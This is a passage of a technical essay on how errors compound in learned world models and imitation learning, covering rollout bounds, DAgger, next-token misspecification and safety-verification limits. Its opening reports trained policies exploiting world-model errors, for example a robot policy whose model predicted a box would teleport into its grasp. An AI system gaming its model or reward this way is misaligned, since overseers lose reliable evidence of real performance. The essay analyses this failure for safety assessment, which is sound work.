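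*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports a similar exploit in training for a humanoid robot. The policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the model predicted that the box would teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot to collect data for correcting the model. This is harmless with a box, but correcting a model of a chemical plant or a car in the same way would require carrying out the dangerous plan.

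A low average error on recorded data gives little protection against such plans. If the share of time a policy spends in each situation is at most C times the share in the recordings, its average one-step error is at most C times the recorded average. For the policy that preferred icy mountain roads, C was 500. If a policy enters a situation that the recordings lack, no finite C exists.

Prediction errors matter most in the simulations that a safety assessment needs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that driving models trained only on safe expert driving tend to fail on hazardous behaviour, which an assessor would want to simulate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that when robots are trained inside a fixed simulator, it fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

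Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's experience, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

If the model's total variation error is at most ε in every state and for every action, the damage from search has a limit. Call a reversal larger than c if the model prefers one policy by more than c while reality prefers the other by more than c. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that with rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur while the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is below

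√(c/ε).

The safe horizon is about 100 steps when ε = 0.0001 and the tolerance is one reward unit. Doubling that horizon requires cutting the model's error to a quarter. The exact version of this limit gives 101 steps and cannot be improved without further assumptions.

### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to stop predicting before the drift gets large. In a branched rollout, the model starts from a state in the recorded data and predicts only k steps ahead, even if the task lasts 1,000 steps. Richard Sutton's Dyna system used this scheme in 1990 with k = 1.

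Janner and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's true value and its value under this scheme. Their formula simplifies to

2r(γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)).

Here r is the largest reward, and ε_π is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. The model's one-step error, ε_m, is averaged over the states the new policy visits. As rollouts get longer, the first term shrinks because the result depends less on the old policy, while the second grows with every step the model predicts.

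Lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound only if ε_m is less than γᵏε_π, so the model's error must be smaller than the change in the policy. If developers know the error only on the old policy's data, the proof adds 2ε_π to it, and the condition can never hold. Taken literally, that version of the bound is lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justified longer rollouts with measurements showing that the error rose more slowly than the proof assumes.

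Even the more favourable version of the bound gives no information about how good the policy is when γ = 0.99, r = 1, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05. With these values, the bound is lowest at k = 69, where it allows an error of about 1,690 in a value that cannot exceed 100. It can still help developers choose a rollout length.

In practice, Janner and colleagues used much shorter rollouts. For the hopping robot, the rollout length k grew from 1 to 15 steps during training; for other tasks it stayed at 1 or grew to 25. Keeping k at 1 for the hopping robot retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well than short ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, their method did as well on a simulated four-legged robot after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. The rewards the model predicted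 for the hopping policy were close to the real ones, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

Later methods change how long rollouts run or where they start. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to where the model appears reliable. WoVR, a robot-training method covered in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), starts its rollouts from selected keyframes so that errors build up over fewer steps.

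Short rollouts are a good way to train a policy. They don't show what the policy will do over 1,000 steps, because the training method relies on a separate estimate of all later rewards, which can be wrong too.

### Other ways to limit drift

Developers can train a model on longer stretches of its own output, so that it learns to continue from imperfect inputs. *AlayaWorld* describes one such method, Stable Video Infinity, which trains a video model to recognise and correct the kinds of error that occur in long rollouts. This training takes a lot of compute, and it cannot correct failures that appear only in rollouts longer than those used in training. *Cycle-World* instead adds a model that predicts the video in reverse, and trains the generator to produce sequences that can be reversed.

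A model can also jump directly to a distant time. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that predicts the result of a sequence of actions from the current state, without using its own intermediate predictions as inputs. Luo and colleagues note that many steps of dynamics are harder to learn than one. If old errors neither grow nor fade, a ten-step jump is worthwhile only when its error is less than ten times the one-step error. The actions must also be known in advance, which rules out a policy that reacts to what happens during the jump.

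Ensembles address exploitation more than drift. Janner and colleagues trained seven networks on different resamplings of the data and picked one at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for a plan to rely on a single network's mistake. Disagreement between the networks can also signal that data are scarce. *HaWMPO* (2026) similarly scores how likely a video model's rollout is to be hallucinated and uses the score to reduce that rollout's influence on training. But networks that share data and a design can all make the same mistake. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* adds that passing such a check does not show that a policy will do better in reality.

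The most effective way to limit drift during operation is to take fresh observations. A controller that replans from a new observation every 25 steps accumulates only 25 steps of drift at a time. With K = 1.01 and a one-step error of 0.001, the accumulated error is at most 0.028, compared with a bound of 2,100 for an uninterrupted rollout of 1,000 steps. An assessor predicting the whole run before deployment has no such observations. And if an action is irreversible, a fresh observation may come too late to prevent the damage.

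### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing confidence in an AI system on proof. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

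A proof about a learned world model can cover every situation the model allows, including ones that no test would have reached, but its guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps is below one in a million, and the model's one-step probabilities are within 0.0001 of the true ones. The true chance of a violation could still be about 9.5%. Optimisation makes this problem worse, because an AI system searching for high-reward plans that pass verification may find harmful ones that pass only because the model is wrong about them.

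A defender of the approach can answer that the model can predict a range of possible next states instead of a single one. If the true state always lies within the range, a proof that covers the whole range holds for any number of steps. Control engineers have achieved this for some systems. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020), in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, derive limits on a model's simulation error that hold indefinitely, and apply their method to data on the rolling motion of an autonomous glider.

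Lauricella and Fagiano's result depends on the strong assumptions that the system is linear and stable, that the noise is bounded, and that enough data would cover all the relevant trajectories. Stability allows the limits to hold indefinitely because old errors die away. In an unstable system, the range keeps widening until it includes unacceptable states and the proof fails. A failed proof leaves the system without a guarantee, but it is much safer than a false proof. The range can also be too narrow, because the method's basic estimate of the worst-case error approaches the true value from below as data accumulate, so it may be too low when data are limited.

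Another reply is to have the verifier check only the next 25 steps from each fresh observation, along with a proof that a simple backup controller can reach a safe state from wherever those steps might end. The risks still add up across these short predictions. If each 25-step window has a 0.01% chance of a serious model error, the total risk over 1,000 steps, or 40 windows, is up to 0.4%. The approach also requires dangers to become visible within the window, while the backup can still avert them. A drone that can land meets this condition much more easily than a system whose mistakes could leak private data or release a pathogen.

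The case for such guarantees is therefore strongest for machines with well-understood physics, reliable sensors and a safe state to fall back on, and much weaker for an AI system that acts through people and institutions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that an unconstrained model of a whole society should not count as a world model, however large or predictive it is. Without a credible limit on such a model's one-step error, a verifier has no sound basis for a proof about the real world.

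## Copying an expert: quadratic and linear growth of error

A learned policy can drift much as a learned world model does, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which developers record an expert at work and train a model to predict the expert's action from the situation. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces imitation learning to Dean Pomerleau, who in 1989 trained a small neural network to predict a driver's steering angle from coarse camera images.

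Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next input, as when a program labels a series of photographs. But when a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert, its mistakes take the car into situations that the recordings rarely show, where it is more likely to err again. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift.

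A low error rate on recordings can hide the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving program that learns to brake if it was already braking, because the driver's previous action nearly always predicts the current one. Suppose a driver changes pedals once in every 100 decisions. A program that always repeats the last action disagrees with the recordings only 1% of the time, but on the road it never changes pedals.

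### Why one mistake can cost the rest of the run

Let ε be the probability that the copy would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the H steps of the expert's own runs. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the copy's loss is the expert's expected total reward minus its own. Ross and Bagnell showed that this loss can be on the order of εH². The upper bound holds without the opening calculation's assumptions that the copy errs at a constant rate and never recovers.

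To derive it, imagine that the expert acts for the first part of a run and then hands over to the copy. Moving the handover one step earlier gives the copy one more action. This makes a difference only if the copy disagrees with the expert in the state that the expert has reached. If so, the copy controls the rest of the run and may lose every remaining reward, which is at most H. With a probability ε_t of disagreement at step t, the change costs at most Hε_t. Moving the handover all the way from the end of the run to the start therefore costs at most

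H(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = εH².

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives a short proof along these lines and an example with three states that comes close to the bound. Every run starts in the first state. One action leads to the second state, which gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the other leads to the third, which gives no reward. The expert always goes to the second state and stays there, for a total reward of H − 1.

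The copy makes the wrong first choice with probability εH and otherwise matches the expert along the expert's path, so its error averaged over the H steps of the expert's runs is ε. In the third state the expert would act differently from the copy, but the expert never goes there, so no recording shows the right action. Once the copy enters the third state, it stays there until the end, which makes its expected loss εH(H − 1).

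With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the copy takes the wrong turn in one run out of ten and loses 99 each time, for an average loss of 9.9. With a 0.001 chance of a first mistake at every step, as in the calculation at the start, the loss is only about 5, because a typical mistake comes halfway through the run. You can't tell from an average error rate which case applies. Ross and Bagnell's example, which Ross and colleagues restate in terms of costs, has the same form as the three-state one: with probability εH, the copy incurs the maximum cost at every step.

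*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², since no run can lose more than H. At ε = 0.001, the bound therefore gives no information about tasks of 1,000 steps or more.

Quadratic growth can also occur when mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next. Suppose every output is either 0 or 1 and should equal the one before it. One slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip reverses it. With a slip rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000. The growth is nearly quadratic at first and slows as second slips become common.

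If the copy reliably recovers, the handover argument gives a much smaller bound. If no mistake can affect rewards for more than ten steps, each disagreement lowers the total reward by at most 10 instead of 100, and the bound for the example falls from 10 to 1. Bagnell suggests treating H as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can do damage, which may be much shorter than the task.

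### DAgger: asking about the copy's own states

A copy needs examples of recovery to learn how to recover. Bagnell describes a simple method for short tasks, in which developers train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening action. Developers run that policy for one step, give control to the expert, and record what the expert does next. The second policy learns from those recordings, and so on. By the fiftieth step, the training data contain the kinds of states that the first 49 policies produce, including the results of their mistakes. But a task of 100 steps needs 100 policies and 100 rounds of data collection, and a long drive would need far more.

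DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a single policy for all the steps. Ross and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first copy on the recordings.
2. Let the copy act. At each step, ask the expert which action would be right, and record the answer without carrying it out.
3. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new copy on the combined data and return to step 2.
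5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best in validation.

In the three-state example, about one in ten of the first copy's runs ends up in the third state. Suppose the expert, if placed there, would return to the rewarding state in one step. The expert's answers would then show the next copy how to leave.

The proof of DAgger's linear bound reverses the order of the handover. This time the copy acts first and the expert finishes the run. Giving the copy one more step matters only if it disagrees with the expert in a state that the copy itself has reached, and the expert takes control again straight afterwards. Recoverability, μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. (Ross and colleagues write it as u.) Each added step costs at most μ times the probability of a disagreement, so the total loss is at most

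μHε.

Here ε is the error rate on the states the copy itself reaches. In the earlier bound, the copy finishes the run after its mistake, so the loss from one mistake can be as large as H.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the results are:

| Case | Where ε is measured | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only at the first step, never repaired | expert's states | 9.9 |
| Mistakes equally likely at every step, never repaired | expert's states | about 5 |
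| Any pattern of mistakes, with μ = 1 | copy's states | at most 0.1 |

The expert's ability to recover from a mistake doesn't guarantee that the copy can. If the expert can leave the third state in one step, μ is 1, because a wrong action followed by the expert's correction loses a single reward. The copy trained by behaviour cloning still loses 9.9, because it never learned the correction.

DAgger also doesn't help much when mistakes are irreversible. If a car drives off a cliff, even an expert driver can't recover, so μ is about as large as the number of steps left. Ross and colleagues point out that the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one. They expect μ to be small when the expert soon returns to the states it would have visited without the mistake. For example, if the effect of a deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step under the expert's control, μ is on the order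 of 10, which would allow a loss of about 1 in the example above.

When the cost merely counts disagreements with the expert, μ is never more than 1. The bound is then about 0.1 disagreements per 100-step run, or one in every ten runs. A safety argument that relies on this bound also needs a limit on how much harm a single disagreement can do.

### What DAgger guarantees and what it needs

The linear bound assumes that training has produced a copy with a low error rate on the states it visits. This is harder to achieve than a low error rate on a fixed set of recordings, because the states change whenever the copy does. Ross and colleagues handle this problem with a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that receive new data in every round. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

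If some policy in the class being trained has an average error of ε over the states from all the rounds, a no-regret algorithm must produce a copy in at least one round whose error on its own states is close to ε. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to μH, and the final bound on the loss is μHε plus a constant. As Bagnell describes it, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve with error ε, or one of the copies imitates the expert well. That copy need not be the last one, although in practice the last one is often good enough.

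The first outcome could occur if, for example, a copy matches the expert on 99.9% of the expert's states but on only 99% of the more varied states it reaches itself. With μ = 1 and H = 100, the bound is then 1 instead of 0.1. The formal results also cover only learning methods with the no-regret property, such as linear predictors, though Bagnell reports that DAgger is remarkably effective even where this condition doesn't strictly hold.

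Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the copy computed its steering angle as a weighted sum of the colour values in a small image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. According to Bagnell, the kart fell three to four times per lap with behaviour cloning. With an earlier interactive method, which gradually replaces the expert's actions with those of a mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of training data per round, the kart never fell.

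In a second test, the copy played Super Mario Bros., and the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against one, a position it had no examples of. DAgger collected examples from those positions and learned to get free. It travelled much farther than the cloned policy but still didn't finish every stage, averaging about 3,000 units in stages around 4,250 units long. Even when error grows linearly, the loss can be large if ε is large.

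The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 82% when the program ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

DAgger also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to let an imperfect copy act, which is fine in a video game but dangerous in traffic. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The expert's job is difficult too. Spencer and colleagues note that people must give quick answers without seeing their effects, like a driver whose steering wheel isn't connected to the car.

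A well-trained copy can also fail because it lacks information. Bagnell describes a drone that flew through dense forest almost as well as the human pilot it learned from. In many of its crashes, the drone dodged one tree, lost sight of it because the camera's view was narrow, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. The drone chose its movements from what it could currently see, so Bagnell suggests giving it a memory.

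If nobody can consult the expert during training, more varied demonstrations may help. Spencer and colleagues consider the case in which the copy is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state. The loss from behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of CμHε and εH². With C = 5 and μ = 1, this limit is 0.5 in the running example. Demonstrations in which the driver sometimes drifts towards the edge of the road and steers back would reduce C.

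### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

The comparison so far, which favours DAgger over behaviour cloning on long tasks, holds the error per step fixed. Developers usually have a fixed number of demonstrations instead. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the loss of a copy trained on n recorded runs. They find that under certain conditions, the loss from behaviour cloning also grows linearly with the length of the task.

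They analyse training with log loss. The log loss on a recorded action is minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gave it, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.01 gives 4.6. The losses over a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy would have made all the same choices in those situations. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

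This allows a standard statistical result to limit the error over whole runs. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcomes in common. Suppose developers choose among |Π| policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's runs and the expert's is at most

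2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the runs doesn't appear in this formula. Foster and colleagues then show that if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, the copy's loss is at most 4R times the squared distance, where R is the range of the total reward.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most about 0.013R. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the limit is 0.013, however many steps the task has. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, H, so the limit is 1.3 for 100 steps and 2.7 for 200. Neural networks can represent infinitely many policies, so the limit for them uses a measure of the policy class's effective size instead of ln |Π|.

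### Why the error isn't amplified

The crucial step in the proof is a symmetry between the expert's runs and the copy's. Either the expert or the copy can act while we check, at every step, whether the other would have done the same. The probability that they agree throughout the run is the same in both cases.

This is because the expert and the copy choose the same actions until their first disagreement, so it makes no difference which of them is in control. More formally, the probability of any particular run without a disagreement is the product of the environment's transition probabilities, the expert's action probabilities and the copy's action probabilities, and this product is the same whether the expert or the copy acts.

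Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate how often the copy will leave the expert's path in use. After that, covariate shift may lead to any number of further mistakes, but their total loss can't exceed R. If p is the probability of at least one disagreement in a run, the expected loss is at most Rp. For a deterministic expert, p is at most a constant times the squared Hellinger distance, which log-loss training keeps small.

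The argument is consistent with the older bound. By the union bound, p is at most Hε, so when R equals H, the loss is at most H × Hε = εH², as before. Ross and Bagnell take ε as given, however long the task is. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's decisions, and if the same rule applies at every step, the extra examples help the copy learn it. The error per step can then fall in proportion to 1/H, which keeps Hε roughly constant.

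The three-state example illustrates the difference. The copy there gave the correct first action a probability of only 0.9. After 100 demonstrations that all begin with this action, the expert's own policy has a much lower log loss, because it gives the recorded first actions a joint probability of 1, while the copy gives them 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Training would produce the flawed copy only if it could not find or represent the expert's policy.

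### The conditions for linear growth

One condition is that the steps share parameters, so that an example from one step helps the copy learn the others. This is plausible for keeping a car in its lane, where the same rule applies from one second to the next, but much less so for an assembly procedure with 100 different operations. If the copy has to choose a separate rule for each step from K candidates, there are Kᴴ possible policies, so ln |Π| is H ln K. With rewards at every step, the limit on the loss again grows with H².

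This helps explain an apparently contradictory result from Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if the expert is deterministic and answers questions during training. They allow the expert's rule to change from step to step, so a longer task has more rules to learn. Interaction doesn't solve that problem, and in the worst case DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning.

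The expert's policy must also belong to the class of policies that developers are training. A human driver probably doesn't follow any rule that a given network can reproduce exactly, and may react to sounds that the recordings leave out. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that when the expert is outside the class, the copy may be unable to stay on the expert's path at all. More data then reduce the error only to some fixed floor, so the older bound applies again. The kart experiment fits this description, since a weighted sum of colour values is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly, and extra laps did not help.

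Finally, the 4R bound requires a deterministic expert. If the expert's choices are partly random, even a perfect copy will often disagree with it, because the two choose separately. Disagreement is then no longer a sign of error, and the developers have to estimate the expert's probabilities.

That can take many more demonstrations. Suppose an expert chooses at random between two routes at the start of a run, and one route earns H in total while the other earns nothing. The recordings show the choices but not the rewards. If the expert takes each route about half the time, a copy that estimates the proportion from n demonstrations is typically off by 0.5/√n, which changes its expected reward by H/(2√n). To keep this change below 1, developers need about 2,500 demonstrations for H = 100 and 10,000 for H = 200. Foster and colleagues show that the number required can grow with H² for experts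 of this kind. The problem is milder when the expert chooses at random only between actions that are about equally good, because errors in the proportions then matter less.

A writer could continue most sentences in several ways, so human text comes from stochastic experts. The most favourable version of the theory therefore doesn't directly cover language models that learn from human text.

### The limits of extra interaction

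Even when all the conditions hold, the loss can't generally shrink faster than in proportion to H/n. Foster and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method, including those that query the expert, even when μ is 1.

A rare situation shows why. Suppose one run in n takes place entirely on an icy road, where only one of two actions earns a reward at each step. The chance that n training runs never include ice is about 37%. In that case the copy has to guess, and on average it loses half of the H rewards when it does meet ice. The expected loss is about

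(1/n) × 0.37 × (H/2) ≈ 0.18 H/n.

Each wrong action adds only 1 to the total loss, so the expert could recover immediately. DAgger still doesn't help, because developers learn the expert's answer only in situations that the training runs reach.

Foster and colleagues also tested the theory in Walker2d, which simulates a two-legged robot, and in an Atari game. With the number of demonstrations fixed, longer runs did not increase the loss relative to the range of the total reward. They report that text-generation experiments were also consistent with the theory. The experts in these tests were trained networks, which another network can imitate closely. The results therefore support the theory where its main condition roughly holds, but they provide much less evidence about copying people.

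Spencer and colleagues had found something similar three years earlier. On common imitation benchmarks, plain behaviour cloning gave excellent results when the model was flexible enough. They concluded that these benchmarks were too easy to reproduce the compounding errors seen in self-driving cars. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that cloning will work on the road.

### Choosing the right bound for a safety argument

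The growth rates below assume a reward of at most 1 per step. Those in the last three rows leave out logarithmic factors and the size of the policy class.

| What stays fixed as the task gets longer | Further conditions | Growth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error per step on the expert's states | none | up to εH² |
| Error per step on the copy's states | one wrong action costs at most μ | up to μHε |
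| Number of demonstrations | deterministic expert in the class, shared rule | H/n |
| Number of demonstrations | deterministic expert in the class, separate rule for each step | H²/n |
| Number of demonstrations | stochastic expert in the class, shared rule | up to H/√n |

Suppose developers have trained a warehouse robot on tasks of 100 steps and measured an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states. If they use the same robot for tasks of 200 steps and the error rate stays the same, the largest loss the older inequality allows rises from 10 to 40. Nothing has reduced the error per step, because the training data and the robot's policy haven't changed. Foster and colleagues' result would apply if the developers recorded the same number of new demonstrations, each 200 steps long, and trained the robot again. The limit on the loss would then only double, under the conditions for a deterministic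 expert with a shared rule.

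## Imitation when the model class is wrong or actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' linear bound for behaviour cloning assumes that the model class contains the expert's policy and that the copy can take exactly the same actions as the expert. Real systems often violate both assumptions. A language model of limited size can't represent everything that shapes human writing, and a driving program will never exactly match a driver's steering angle. If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, training may produce a model much worse than the best one in the class. If actions are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

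### When no model in the class is right

Language models learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions, and developers usually minimise the log loss summed over all tokens.

Sometimes no model in the class matches the target distribution, which may be the true distribution of text or the outputs of a larger model that developers want to copy. This is called misspecification, and developers can then at best find the closest model in the class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token training can produce a model much farther from the target than the closest one, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The paper measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions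 over whole sequences. If each sequence is scored between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the target distribution's by at most the square root of this distance.

In their example, the closest model has a squared distance of at most ε², but training selects a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H until it levels off at a constant. With ε² = 0.0001 and sequences of H = 1,000 tokens, the selected model's squared distance is on the order of 0.1. Since ε² describes whole sequences, it will often grow with H too, which makes ε²H grow faster than linearly.

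### How a rare prompt spoils the common answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example that can be worked by hand. A program answers each prompt with a string of H zeros and ones. For common prompts, the right answer is a series of fair coin tosses. One in every H prompts is rare, and its right answer is all ones.

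The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. Raising θ makes ones more likely after both kinds of prompt, but much more so after the rare one. For H = 100, the two extreme settings compare as follows:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a one after a common prompt (correct: 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Chance of a one after the rare prompt (correct: 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Average log loss per string | 69.3 | 69.1 |
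| Squared Hellinger distance from the truth | 0.020 | 0.081 |

The setting θ = 0 is about as close as this class can get to the truth, but the log loss is lowest at θ = 1. Moving from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on the rare prompt from 69.3 to 31.3. This prompt appears once in 100 times, so the change reduces the average loss by 0.38. The loss on common prompts rises by only about 0.12, so the overall average still falls.

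The trade has no practical benefit. The correct string of 100 ones has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ at θ = 0 and about 10⁻¹⁴ at θ = 1, so the model will practically never produce it either way. But its answers to common prompts now contain 52.5 ones on average instead of 50, and this small shift changes the probability of some events by about 20 percentage points.

The Hellinger distance limits how much one prompt can matter, since a completely wrong answer to the rare prompt adds at most 2/H. The log loss has no such limit, and the loss for a wrong answer can be proportional to H. As H grows, the trained model's squared distance stays above 0.06, while the best achievable squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/H. The trained model's error is therefore about 4 times the best achievable error for 100 tokens, 32 times for 1,000 and 309 times for 10,000.

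Covariate shift doesn't cause this. Each token in the example is independent of the earlier ones, so no mistake leads to another. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor of order H can arise with any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger, so asking the expert more questions doesn't solve the problem.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that whether the error appears to grow also depends on how one measures it. With unlimited data, log-loss training finds the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the example, that divergence is about 0.44 for strings of any length, so a correct proof that training achieves the best possible divergence wouldn't show that the model is close to the truth.

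### What better training can achieve

The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate models with one another on whole sequences, always comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error. But it has to search for a model that compares well with every other model in the class, which is impractical for large classes.

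Autoregressive linear models are a test case for what faster methods can do. They compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can guarantee a constant factor, or even one that grows like log H. The table lists the guarantees and limits for each approach, ignoring constants.

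| Training method | Factor on the best achievable squared error | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-estimator | constant | impractical |
| Log loss | H or worse | practical |
| Any other sum of per-step losses | at least H in the worst case | varies |
| Log loss with smoothing | about H | practical, but needs the expert's own probabilities |
| Relaxed ρ-estimator (linear models, two possible tokens) | H/K | polynomial for any fixed K, but rises with K |
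| Reweighted training (linear models, two possible tokens) | √H, or the number of parameters if that is smaller | polynomial |

Ordinary log loss can do worse than H because it becomes infinite if a model assigns zero probability to even one token that occurs. This rules the model out, however good it is otherwise. Smoothing limits this penalty.

Jiang and colleagues' reweighted method, in the last row, reduces the influence of a few exceptional sequences, such as answers to the rare prompt, that would otherwise dominate training. For 10,000 tokens, it lowers the factor from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. The researchers also prove that √H is the limit for efficient methods that return a model from the class and must work for any number of parameters. The proof assumes that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer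 scientists believe. It is still unknown whether an efficient method could do better by returning a model from outside the class.

These factors describe the worst case, and nobody has shown that large language models come close to it. Still, they mean that having a good model in the class and training to convergence on plenty of data does not guarantee a good trained model. An assessor needs to test complete outputs, including answers to common prompts, since training on rare prompts may have made those answers worse.

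### Why exact agreement fails for continuous actions

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues bound the copy's loss by the probability that it ever disagrees with the expert. With continuous actions, that probability is usually 1. Suppose the right steering angle varies gradually with the car's position. From 1,000 examples, a copy can learn the angle to within about 0.001, but it will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. The bound then doesn't rule out losing the whole reward.

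Rounding the actions would make exact agreement possible again, but it would also add a small error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially.

The result holds even in systems that look safe. Without control, the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, which is the damped case of the recursion (L below 1). The effect also dies away when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state.

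Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems in which a learner can achieve a small error, ε, on the expert's own states. In use, however, the error of any smooth copy is at least of order

1.05ᴴ·ε

in at least one system of the family, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the copy's actions may vary. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A "smooth copy" here looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly, and any randomness is the same in every state. The result covers every way of training such a copy from demonstrations, including methods that know the cost of each outcome, as long as the learner can't experiment with the system.

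### Two systems that the data can't tell apart

The proof relies on a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the systems behave as follows when nobody controls them:

- In system A, the next x₁ is 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂, and the next x₂ is 0.6x₂ − 0.3x₁.
- In system B, the next x₁ is −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂, and the next x₂ is 0.6x₂.

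Both are stable. In A, x₁ would grow by itself, but a positive x₁ lowers x₂, which then pulls x₁ back down.

Every demonstration in this part of the construction starts with x₁ = 0. The expert subtracts 0.3x₂ from x₁ at each step, which keeps x₁ at zero while x₂ shrinks. This looks exactly the same in both systems. The copy learns to subtract 0.3x₂ too, but it has no data on what to do when x₁ isn't zero. Suppose it then adds a·x₁ for some number a. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1.2 + a in system A and by −0.95 + a in system B:

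| Copy's response to x₁ | Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1.2 (what A's expert would do) | 0 | −2.15 |
| a = 0.95 (what B's expert would do) | 2.15 | 0 |
| a = 0 (ignore x₁) | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| a = −0.125 (best compromise) | 1.075 | −1.075 |

No value of a works in both systems. Even ignoring x₁ fails in A, because the effect of x₂ on x₁ kept A stable, and the copy has learned to cancel it. With the best compromise, a deviation of 0.001 grows to more than 1 within 100 steps. A policy that never acts would be stable in both systems but wouldn't imitate the expert.

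To move x₁ away from zero, the full construction starts half the runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from a finite number of examples. The copy's small error there shifts x₁ slightly, and the next steps amplify the shift.

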